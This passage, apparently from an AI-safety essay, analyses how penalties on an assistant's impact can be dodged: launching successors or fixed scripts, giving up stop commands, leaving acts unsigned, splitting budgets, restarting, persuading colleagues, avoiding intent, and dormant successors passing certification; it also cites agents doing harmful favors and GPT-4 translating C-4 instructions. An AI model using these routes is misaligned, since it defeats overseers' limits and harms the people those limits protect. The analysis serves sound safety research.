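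Let $M$ be the refund program's reply, $X$ the customer's response and $C$ whether the ticket closes. If refunds stopped closing tickets, the program would still refund everyone, so it isn't an agent and its 1,000 replies don't count. The supervisor would leave the two clerks where they were if moving them no longer helped the other team, so the supervisor is an agent and the decision to move them counts. The rule fails both the leak test and the spread test on the cases that designers wanted it to separate.

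Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on a thermostat as on the rock. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. A penalty could use this broader unit. The refund program's replies would then count, because the assistant created the program and would have written a different one if refunds didn't close tickets. But so would anything else the assistant arranged for a purpose, such as an inbox sorted so that colleagues see the angriest customers first.

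Armstrong's example in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is harder to accommodate. The second robot in the gridworld only has to go straight, so it needs no intelligence and could even be a boulder. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if a boulder rolling past the red button decided to turn south, because momentum fixes its path, much as programming fixes a simple robot's. An assistant penalized only for successors that are agents would avoid the penalty by using boulders instead.

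If the assistant used a fixed program, it would lose the ability to respond to surprises, and the program's text would still count as the assistant's output. A script containing 1,000 individually written replies would incur about the same penalty as writing them directly. This limits the loophole to short programs with large effects, but a program that refunds everyone is very short.

The definition also doesn't always separate one agent from another. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm groups decisions by the goals they serve. When a human and a robot share one goal, it assigns all of their decisions to a single agent, a fault the researchers hope to fix. A colleague who wants exactly what the assistant wants could count as part of the assistant.

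The result also depends on which variables the designers record. If they leave out a decision but include its direct effects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions. The program's replies would have been different if refunds didn't close tickets, so the algorithm labels them as decisions unless the graph includes the assistant's choice of program.

### What the agent controls

Designers could instead count whatever the assistant controls, including fixed scripts. This rewards the assistant for giving up control, as agent-indexed measures do when they limit gains in power. If the refund program obeys a stop command from the assistant, its replies count and the total is 2,312 nats. Removing the command excludes those replies and cuts the total to 9.9 nats. Armstrong writes that an agent building an evasive successor would program it as early as possible and make the programming hard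 to change. The company wants a program that can still be changed, because someone who can stop it after 50 refunds can prevent the other 950.

The rule also has trouble with influence over people. Suppose the supervisor follows the assistant's staffing advice nine times in ten because the advice is good. If that counts as control, the assistant is penalized for being a trusted adviser. If it doesn't, the assistant can steer a colleague into running the refund program and avoid the penalty for the refunds.

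Designers could remove the reward for giving up control by counting any program the assistant has ever controlled. The assistant controlled the refund program while writing it, so the program would still count if the assistant later deleted the stop command. But the rule would then depend on where a program came from rather than on who controls it now.

### What the agent launched

A launch rule counts everything the assistant built or started, whether it is an agent, a script or a boulder, and whether or not anyone can still stop it. The rule passes the spread test because it doesn't count customers and supervisors, whom the assistant didn't create.

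Counting only successors fails the leak test because the assistant can get work done without launching anything. It can send a request to an AI system that another company already runs, or persuade a colleague to start the refund program. Naiff and Goel compare such persuasion to the problem of keeping an AI confined when it can talk to its guards. Counting everyone the assistant asks to act would cover both cases, but it would also count a customer who confirms an address at the assistant's request.

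One commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* said the loophole in attainable utility exists because the measure does not distinguish humans from successors. The commenter gave an example of how hard the distinction can be. Alice and Bob have a son, Carl, who breaks a vase. Whether his parents are responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. Under the launch rule, they are equally responsible whether Carl is three or 43. Under a control rule, his age matters, but parents who never try to control him are not responsible.

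Turner replies that responsibility is a red herring in impact measurement. This is right for a measure that tracks the vase, because the difference between a whole vase in the baseline world and a broken one in the actual world is the same whoever broke it. But designers adopt a launch rule to avoid measuring the whole world. Once they count only some broken vases, they have to decide which ones the agent is responsible for.

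Courts often answer such questions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that an employer is generally liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs. An act falls outside that scope if it differs in kind from the authorized work, happens far from the authorized time or place, or does too little to serve the employer. Applying this test to successors would encourage narrow job descriptions. The assistant could authorize its program only to write replies, and any refunds would then fall outside the program's job. Employers are also liable for careless hiring and supervision, but someone would have to judge what counts as careless.

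The rule that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI systems is easier to apply. They want the law to recognize an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. An A-corp acts only through a secure digital credential, and anything an AI system does under that credential is the company's act. The company can't escape liability by arguing that a sub-agent exceeded its authority. The AI system that holds the main key can issue limited tokens to others, so that one may inspect network settings and another may spend up to $100. Every action is signed, so investigators can trace it through the chain of tokens to the main key and its human owner.

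Designers could use the same idea as a counting rule, so that an act counts if it uses authority that came from the assistant. If the assistant gave the refund program its access to the refund account, the refunds count, even if the program is a fixed script that nobody can stop. They also count if the assistant gave its token to an outside system instead of launching a program. Customers and supervisors act on their own authority, so their reactions don't count. This credential rule gets more of the cases right than the agency, control or launch rules do.

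But the assistant can still persuade a colleague to run the program under the colleague's own login, and some harmful acts need no token at all. The paper by Arbel and colleagues opens with a story in which a group of AI systems tries to speed up a home internet connection and ends up using a defense contractor's network by entering default passwords. By the time investigators arrive, some of the systems no longer exist, and nobody admits to running another of them. Under the paper's proposal, an A-corp legally acts only if someone uses its certificate. An agent that is penalized only for signed acts therefore has a reason to leave acts unsigned.

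A penalty can also fail if it is applied to the wrong set of systems. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whose misdeeds are always blamed on Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both are content as long as either succeeds, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. Two assistants with the same goal but separate budgets could work the same way, with one using up its budget on launches while the other keeps its own intact.

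### Requiring successors to carry the penalty

Designers can restrict what the assistant may build instead of deciding afterwards whose acts count. Yudkowsky's requirement that a mild optimizer build only equally mild ones is one such restriction. An agent that accepts any good-enough plan wouldn't follow it by default. In *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky calls such an agent reflectively consistent, because it would accept a plan to build another agent like itself, but not reflectively stable, because it may also accept a plan to build a maximizer.

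In a toy simulation in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a safeguard fails to pass to a successor. The agent runs a factory that makes petrol cars, and people can press a button to stop production. The agent can also build a second production line run by a sub-agent that either obeys or ignores a stop signal. An agent without any safeguard has a reason to avoid building a line that ignores the signal, because it takes into account what would happen after someone pressed the button. One version designed to accept the button is indifferent to building that line. Only a version with an additional term avoids it.

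Suppose each of the assistant's successors must stay within 10 nats of the clerk. The program that refunds everyone diverges by 2,303 nats, so the rule excludes it. But like any norm based on the clerk, the rule also excludes most programs that never vary their replies. Even if designers compare only refund decisions, a program that never gives refunds diverges by about 105 nats, because the clerk gives refunds 10% of the time. To stay within 10 nats, a successor must vary its choices much as the clerk does, which practically limits the assistant to building imitations of the clerk.

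The rule also doesn't limit how many imitations the assistant builds. Ten thousand exact copies of the clerk add no divergence beyond that of launching them. If the clerk would send an unhappy customer one polite reminder, and the copies can't see each other's messages, the customer may get 10,000 reminders.

### Fresh and shared budgets

The inheritance rule could give each successor its own 10 nats or make the assistant and all its successors share 10. Suppose launching successors is routine, so the launches add almost nothing to the divergence. The assistant divides the 1,000 tickets equally among some number of agents, and each agent raises its refund rate as far as its budget allows. The clerk would give 100 refunds in all.

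| Division of the tickets | Extra refunds with 10 nats each | Extra refunds with 10 nats in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 agent with 1,000 tickets | 45 | 45 |
| 10 agents with 100 tickets each | 157 | 45 |
| 250 agents with 4 tickets each | 900 | 45 |

In the last row, each agent refunds all four of its customers, which uses 9.2 nats of its budget. Every agent stays within its limit, and together they do exactly what the refund program did. An inheritance rule with fresh budgets therefore fails the leak test even if every successor follows it perfectly.

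Agents with fresh budgets can also split a single rare act between them. Suppose an act has a one-in-a-million chance under the clerk because it takes two steps, each with a one-in-1,000 chance. One agent would need 13.8 nats to be certain of taking both steps, which exceeds its budget. Two agents can each take one step using 6.9 nats.

A shared budget prevents both kinds of evasion. If $\pi_i$ is the policy of agent $i$, with the assistant as agent 0, the requirement is

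$$\sum_{i=0}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_0^{\text{clerk}})\big]\le B,$$

where each term covers everything that agent does. By the chain rule, the whole team's outputs are then within $B$ nats of what they would be if the clerk did each agent's job. The earlier bounds on rare events and on average changes apply to the team as they did to a single agent.

The budget must also keep the original clerk as its reference. If each successor instead treats its maker's behavior as the base policy, changes compound over generations. With quantilizers at $q=0.01$, each generation can make an event 100 times as likely, so after three generations a chance of one in a million could become a certainty.

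*Embedded Agency* gives another reason to avoid fresh budgets for successors. An agent that is part of its environment has no deep reason to treat its future self differently from a successor it builds, since both are parts of the world that its present choices affect. If a new successor gets another 10 nats, a restarted assistant arguably should too, so the assistant could renew its budget by restarting.

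Sharing a divergence budget also gives the assistant a reason to supervise its successors. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI systems managing a company's limited assets will grant broad permissions only to systems they trust, and will audit the rest, because any waste leaves less for their own goals. A shared divergence budget would be such an asset. If each successor got a fresh budget instead, a careless one would use up nothing that the assistant could have used.

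It is hard to choose the size of the shared budget. Ten nats spread over the 1,500 steps that Kimi K2.5 can coordinate would be about 0.007 nats each, enough to raise the probability of a 10% option to 13.6%. The team would do little that a team of clerks wouldn't. With 500 nats it could do more useful things that clerks wouldn't, but one sub-agent could then use most of the budget on a single disastrous act. Capping each agent as well as the team would prevent that, although several agents could still divide the act between them.

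### Who checks the successor

An inheritance rule also needs someone to confirm that each successor complies. Hudson (2025) meets this problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which studies corrigible goals. These goals give an agent no reason to resist changes that people send through designated channels. A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and any agents it gives a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. To state this formally, Hudson assumes a set of actions that create noncompliant agents. Designers would have to know which actions belong to that set. Hudson explains elsewhere that they can't expect to list every way of blocking a shutdown signal, because there may be too many and the AI may notice some that humans missed. A list of ways to build a noncompliant successor would be incomplete for the same reasons.

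The assistant could check its own successors, but it would gain from being lenient. Even an honest assistant might be unable to judge a successor more capable than itself. *Embedded Agency* describes the trust it would need. Someone driving to a new city plans the route and relies on their later self to work out each movement. An agent would similarly have to trust that its successor was pursuing the right goals, even if it couldn't predict exactly what the successor would do. The known mathematical results cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for an acceptable score. Agents that trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning run into logical inconsistency.

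An outside checker has to check only a penalty, which is simpler than a goal. If the successor is a language model, the checker can run it and compare the probability of each output with the clerk's. A vendor that keeps its model private might refuse to provide those probabilities. Nayebi proves that checkers can efficiently certify an agent's safety over a limited number of steps, and that a zero-knowledge proof can then convince others without revealing anything else. Such a proof might let the vendor keep its model private, but a successor that stayed dormant until after the last certified step would still pass.

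### Teams with one launch channel

Most of these rules work better in a managed team of language-model agents, where a platform logs every output and an orchestrator can create sub-agents only with a spawn command. *Embedded Agency* contrasts real agents, which have no well-defined input and output channels, with a person playing a video game through a screen and a controller. A managed platform makes its agents' situation more like the player's.

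| Counting rule | What the platform makes possible | What the rule still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Testing copies of a sub-agent by telling them that their actions have different consequences | Fixed scripts that sub-agents write and run |
| Control | Keeping a stop command that the orchestrator can't remove | Programs running outside the platform |
| Launch | Listing every sub-agent and what created it | Requests to outside systems |
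| Credential | Tracing each tool call to the orchestrator | Acts that need no token, or that people carry out under their own logins |
| Inheritance with a shared budget | Adding up every sub-agent's divergence and stopping the team at the limit | The number of sub-agents, and systems with unknown probabilities |

The platform can enforce a shared budget without relying on the sub-agents' goals. It calculates the log-ratio for each token, adds the results across the team and refuses any output that would take the total past the limit. Because the platform does the counting, the orchestrator can't gain by giving up control of a sub-agent or by building one that ignores the penalty. With a separate limit on the number of sub-agents, this arrangement is nearly stable for work that stays on the platform.

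The designers would also have to limit what leaves the logged system. They can stop sub-agents from running code that starts unlogged programs, and they can allow requests only to outside systems that accept the same accounting. These limits make the team less useful, because many of the tools it would otherwise call belong to vendors that don't accept that accounting.

Messages to people are harder to restrict because answering people is the team's job. The platform can log a message and calculate its divergence from what the clerk would have written, but it doesn't count what the reader does next. If the clerk often tells colleagues about programs that save time, the assistant can mention the refund program in the same words, and a colleague may run it.

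## Counting only effects that take certain paths or were intended

When a colleague reads a message and runs the refund program, or a supervisor sees an empty inbox and moves two clerks, a person is reacting to the assistant's work. Rules about who acted therefore have trouble telling these cases apart. Designers could instead choose which effects to count based on how they come about, such as the route an effect takes or whether the assistant was aiming at it.

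### Penalizing some routes and not others

Suppose the designers draw three routes from the assistant's output $A$:

$$A\to P\to R,\qquad A\to K\to R,\qquad A\to H\to C\to S.$$

On the first route, the assistant launches a program $P$, which gives refunds $R$. On the second, colleagues take an action $K$ that leads to refunds. On the third, the assistant's own replies $H$ produce satisfied customers $C$, and the supervisor then changes the staffing $S$. The designers penalize effects along the first route and exempt those along the third.

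They then need to measure the effect that travels along one route alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines such effects without requiring anyone to hold the other routes fixed. Variables on the chosen route respond to what the agent did, and everything else enters the calculation as it would have been after some reference action. Take the clerk's behavior as the reference, and write $R(p,k)$ for the refunds when program $p$ runs and colleagues do $k$. The effect through the program is

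$$\mathbb E[R(p,k_0)]-\mathbb E[R(p_0,k_0)],$$

where a zero marks what would have happened with the clerk. The refund program gives 1,000 refunds and the clerk 100, so the effect is 900. The supervisor's decision adds nothing. On this graph the rule handles both cases correctly, but the designers drew the graph with those two cases in mind.

The rule fails to count an effect that needs two routes at once. Suppose the program can exceed the clerk's usual refund rate only with an access code, and the assistant gets the code by asking a colleague. The clerk would never have asked, so $k_0$ contains no access code, and without it the program gives the usual 100 refunds. The effect along the penalized route is zero, although customers received 900 extra refunds. Penalizing the colleague's route separately also gives zero, because the access code does nothing without the program. Only a penalty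 on both routes together counts the 900 extra refunds.

Designers also have to decide whether to penalize effects that take an unlisted route. If they don't, the assistant can look for a route that nobody listed, such as a request to an outside AI system. If they penalize every route they haven't exempted, they have to foresee each ordinary reaction, and a customer who praises the company to a friend adds to the penalty until someone exempts that too. The assistant can also use an exempt route to cause effects that should be penalized. For example, it could write to 1,000 customers that the form on the company's website approves every refund claim. The customers would be satisfied, and the company would lose the money through the exempt route.

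The designer has to draw the causal graph, since the problem doesn't supply one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) concede in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that in real settings it is unclear which variables to include, and that choosing which ones to protect is a complicated ethical decision.

### Removing the reason to launch a successor

Farquhar and colleagues use routes to change the agent's reward instead of adding a penalty. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit, such as a person's political beliefs. The agent scores each action $a$ as though the delicate part $Z$ had developed as it would have after a default action $\bar a$:

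$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a}).$$

Nothing the agent does can change $Z_{\bar a}$, so it can't raise its score by influencing $Z$.

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. The path-specific agent scores the short way as though the person were still there, so it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

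In the ticket example, let $Z$ be the programs running on the company's server, and suppose the clerk would not have launched one that day. If the assistant launches the refund program and then does nothing, 1,000 tickets close but the assistant scores zero. If it works like the clerk, it scores 600. It also gains nothing by persuading a colleague to launch the program, because that changes $Z$ too. It has no reason to stop the supervisor from moving two clerks, since no penalty applies to the move. This is an advantage over the penalties on effects, nearly all of which had trouble with the spread test.

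The leak test is harder to pass. A vendor's AI system isn't a program on the company's server, so the assistant still earns full reward if it sends the tickets there. If the designers add outside systems to $Z$, the assistant has to find another way, but it also stops earning anything from useful delegation. The assistant would also rely on a harmful program that someone else had already started, just as the agent uses the short way once it is clear.

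Removing a reason to cause an effect also doesn't make the effect small. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the agent may still change the delicate part systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else. Suppose the server runs any file in a certain folder, and the assistant saves its drafts there because the folder is convenient. Programs then start even though the assistant gains nothing from them. The method is safe only if careless actions are unlikely to damage the delicate part, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability (unrelated to the stable positions of premise 5). They think it would be hard to prove in any real case.

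Their second experiment, done without it, simulates a service that recommends ten types of article to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. The designers treat the users' tastes as delicate. Removing the incentive to influence tastes slowed their drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But tastes still drifted, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat.

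Side effects can also happen to correlate with the reward. Farquhar and colleagues connect this problem to an objection in Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*. If a delicate variable carries information about the reward, an agent may push it steadily in one direction even though it has no incentive to. For example, the articles a user finds most interesting might also be the ones that radicalize them, and the replies that close tickets fastest might be the ones that make customers give up on the company.

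Measuring effects by route is also difficult. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single step. The inbox after the first reply influences later events along both penalized and exempt routes, so the calculation would have to use the inbox's actual contents for one kind of route and its default contents for the other. A simulator can calculate both versions, but a company has only the actual inbox.

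*MONA* (2025) applies the same reasoning to time. It trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an approval score, and proves that the agent then has no incentive to control any state after the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all of them. This helps with dormant successors, which evade occupancy penalties and short forecasts by waiting. The assistant gets no reward from what a program does next month. However, it may still get approval for launching the program if the approver doesn't recognize what the program will do.

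### What the agent was aiming at

Designers could also count only the effects that the agent intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition of intention that doesn't require looking for intentions inside the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

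Suppose again that each closed ticket earns one point, and the refund program closes 1,000 tickets while the clerk's method closes 600. Customers who get refunds stop writing, which closes their tickets. If all 1,000 refunds were guaranteed under either method, the clerk's method would also close every ticket, and the program would have no advantage over it. The assistant therefore intends the refunds as a means to its goal, and a penalty on intended effects would count them.

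Suppose the refunds also leave the company unable to pay its suppliers, and the assistant knows this. The program would still earn 400 more points than the clerk's method if the suppliers were going to go unpaid anyway, so the harm is foreseen but not intended, and the penalty doesn't count it. Ward and colleagues chose this narrow sense of intent deliberately. They also describe a broader sense, indirect intent, which includes the almost certain side effects of what an agent aims at. That would cover the harm to the suppliers, but also the supervisor's decision to move two clerks, which is just as predictable.

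Even the narrow sense has trouble with the spread test. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path from the agent's decision to its reward, and most of what lies on that path is the job itself. When a customer reads a correct reply and withdraws a complaint, a ticket closes, so the assistant intended the withdrawal. The assistant is therefore penalized for satisfying customers but not for the staffing change. The designers would need to exempt intended effects that are part of doing the job well, and the definition doesn't distinguish those from other intended effects.

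Delegation makes it easy to avoid intending harm, because intention depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian is the uncle, but Louis didn't intend that death. Likewise, an assistant that tells a capable successor to close the tickets, without working out how the successor will do it, need not intend any refunds. An assistant penalized only for intended effects therefore has a reason not to find out. Two assistants that back each other up can also avoid the penalty. By the definition, an agent never intends an outcome that would have occurred whatever it did, so if each would launch the refund program when the other didn't, neither intends the refunds.

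The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, permits some harms as foreseen side effects that it would forbid as means. The standard contrast is between a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale and one who hits a military target, knowing that just as many civilians will die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the problem of closeness, which is that some harms are so closely tied to an agent's means that it is hard to say whether they are part of the means or follow from them. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* explains that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

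Suppose the refund account holds exactly enough for 1,000 refunds. The assistant intends to give 1,000 refunds, but whether it intends to empty the account is less clear. If the designers' graph has a variable for the balance with no arrow toward closed tickets, the assistant doesn't intend to empty the account. If they record refunds only as changes in the balance, the balance becomes the means of closing tickets, and the assistant does intend to empty the account. The assistant and its plan are the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution to the problem has emerged.

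The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a different distinction, which that entry also describes. For Quinn, a harm is more serious if the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose and they are harmed at least partly through that involvement. If the assistant persuades a colleague to run the program and the company fires the colleague for it, the harm counts as more serious even though the assistant never wanted anyone fired. This handles persuasion better than the other rules do, but the harm to the unpaid suppliers still counts as less serious because the assistant didn't involve them in anything.

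Plausible versions of the doctrine also require the good effect to be large enough to justify the foreseen harm, and require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. To apply those conditions, designers would have to measure foreseen harm, which brings back the problems of counting whatever the agent can foresee. They also can't avoid value judgments by asking people what the agent intended. According to the encyclopedia, experiments by Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it.

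Ward and colleagues also offer a practical test of intent: guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behavior. They asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests it had intended to get the user medical attention.

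The test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." The extra sentence probably alerted GPT-4 to what the text was, or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless, but a naive reading of the test would be that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. If designers penalized agents based on the test, an agent could also avoid the penalty by behaving the same way whether or not the outcome was guaranteed.

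### Assuming the worst in unfamiliar states

Jeremy Gillen's proposal to draw boundaries around familiar states doesn't depend on routes or intentions. It builds on infrafunctions, in which an agent considers a set $\mathcal V$ of utility functions and chooses a distribution $\mu$ over its options to solve

$$\max_\mu\;\min_{V\in\mathcal V}\;\mathbb E_\mu[V].$$

In *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, Diffractor presents this as a way to make cautious randomizing last. An agent with one ordinary utility function gains nothing by randomizing, except between options tied for best, so it has a reason to rewrite itself to stop. An agent that plans for the worst has a reason to keep randomizing, because any single option might be a disaster according to some $V$ in the set. Diffractor proves that such an agent can update its set as it learns without ever expecting to do better by adopting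 different goals. Gillen adds that such an agent would build successors that randomize in the same way, which is what an inheritance rule is meant to impose from outside.

Diffractor also calculates what this caution amounts to. If the agent's utility function $U$ is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on average under the base policy $\nu$, which is the condition that leads to quantilizing, the agent maximizes

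$$\mathbb E_\mu[U]-\varepsilon\,\max_x\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}.$$

If the limit applies to the root mean square error instead, the penalty becomes $\varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mu\|\nu)}$, which is close to the one Laidlaw and colleagues used. The agent then favors options in proportion to how far they exceed a threshold. If the limit applies only to the largest error, the agent takes the best option that the base policy might choose.

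These are divergence penalties, so moving from options to whole histories changes less than one might expect. Let $x$ be everything that happens, including the program's replies, and let $\nu$ be the distribution over histories that the clerk would produce. The ratio $\mu(x)/\nu(x)$ equals the ratio for the outputs in $x$, because the factors for everyone else's responses cancel as before. So if the only reference is the clerk's own world, assuming the worst about histories doesn't count successors.

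Boundaries do count effects that the assistant causes by delegating. Suppose the clerk's records never show more than 150 refunds in a day, and the designers draw a boundary at 200. If refunds exceed 200, the worst utility function in the set subtracts 10,000 points. The refund program earns 1,000 points for closed tickets but loses 10,000 for crossing the boundary, so the assistant prefers the clerk's method, which earns 600. A program that might cross the boundary beats the clerk's method only if its chance of crossing is below 4%. The same points are subtracted whether the refunds come from a program, a colleague or a vendor's system, so delegation offers no advantage for any effect that the boundary covers and the assistant can foresee.

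Gillen wants the boundaries to be simple, so that an agent can learn them from a few examples or an abstract description, and conservative, so that they hold up when an agent searches for gaps. But conservative boundaries can block useful work, since a day when the assistant answers 1,000 tickets correctly is also unlike anything in the clerk's records. If the boundary covers tickets as well as refunds, the assistant can't do much more than the clerk did.

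The spread test is the bigger problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the supervisor adopts a new scheme under which the company will give 300 refunds a day. The expected loss is 2,000 points, twice what the assistant could earn by clearing the whole inbox. If the assistant can talk the supervisor out of the scheme, it scores higher by spending the day arguing and leaving every ticket unanswered. Gillen thought this incentive was unavoidable. A second boundary, around the agent's own behavior, would rule out locking the supervisor in an office but not arguing about refund policy, which clerks do all the time.

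Designers could subtract points only when a crossing wouldn't have happened if the clerk had been in the assistant's place. The assistant would then have no reason to oppose a scheme the supervisor would have adopted anyway. But this rule needs the base-policy world as a baseline, and it still penalizes the assistant if the supervisor can afford the scheme only because of the assistant's good work.

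### Penalizing a list of harms

The remaining option is to list particular harms and penalize those. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this on language-model agents that do favors for one another.

Two agents work in a shared codebase, each with its own tasks and score. One needs a change to a file that the other owns. It is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the reviewer has stopped responding. The owner can make the change, but nobody has told it to help and it earns nothing by helping. Other teams, which never appear in the scenario, run services that depend on the same files.

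In the tasks used to test the penalty, the obvious change breaks one of those services, but a more careful change doesn't. For example, one agent needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but the shared limit is 100. Raising the limit changes it for every team, while adding a separate setting affects only the agent that asked. A favor counts as harmful if an absent team's tests fail afterwards and undoing the favor makes them pass again.

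Under the penalty, both agents lost 10 points for each failed test that belonged to an absent team, the same amount they earned for passing one of their own. Two other groups of agents got feedback instead of a penalty. Raw feedback listed the failed tests, the files involved and who had changed them. Causal feedback traced each failure further by restoring one item at a time, leaving all other edits in place, and checking whether the test passed. In one case, an agent had added "chat" to the front of a list of message channels, and restoring this list alone repaired another team's alerts.

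Each condition had 20 runs of ten tasks. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Harmful favors | Share of favors that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 (77.5%) | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 (70.5%) | 34 | 24.1% |
| Raw feedback | 165 (82.5%) | 42 | 25.5% |
| Causal feedback | 174 (87.0%) | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors. Favors overall also fell, but with 200 tasks per condition, that drop is small enough that it could be chance. In some of the examples Choudhury and colleagues describe, the owner made no change, and in one of these the earlier favor had been safe. In others, the agent that needed the change proposed a narrower version and the owner made it. Causal feedback had the lowest rate of harm per favor, but agents did more favors under it, so the number of harmful favors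 was about the same as with the penalty.

These results are encouraging for a penalty that leaves ordinary cooperation alone. The penalty also treated both agents alike, so for a harm on the list, the agent that needed the change couldn't avoid the penalty by getting the other to do the work.

The same study gives some evidence against rules about routes. In a separate test, agents did favors on 86% of tasks. When told to send requests only to the reviewer, they stopped asking each other directly but still did favors on 61% of tasks, because owners read the requests in a shared channel and volunteered. The share of favors that did harm hardly changed, from 44.7% to 44.4%. Telling agents to make only the changes their own task needed stopped all favors, including the harmless ones.

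The experiment can't show how well such a penalty would restrain an agent trained to get around it, because Choudhury and colleagues stated the penalty in the agents' instructions and didn't train them on it. Agents under the penalty also received repeated reports of the harm, so this information may have produced much of the effect, as it did in the feedback conditions. The tests of the penalty used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, favors by Claude-Sonnet-5.5 did harm at most 1.4% of the time, so the choice of model can matter more than the penalty. No agent launched a successor, and each task began with a fresh copy of the code, so delayed harm couldn't occur.

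More importantly, someone had written a test for every harm that counted. The code is also easy to copy, so restoring one item and rerunning the tests gives a clear answer. No such test exists for a supplier who goes unpaid next spring, unless the designers thought of that harm beforehand. A divergence penalty was supposed to protect the company from harms they hadn't thought of.

The agents also lost points for any failed test, no matter who caused it. This created no problem in the experiment because the absent teams never changed anything. In a working company, an agent would lose points whenever another team broke its own service, and the agent could protect its score by keeping that team from making changes.
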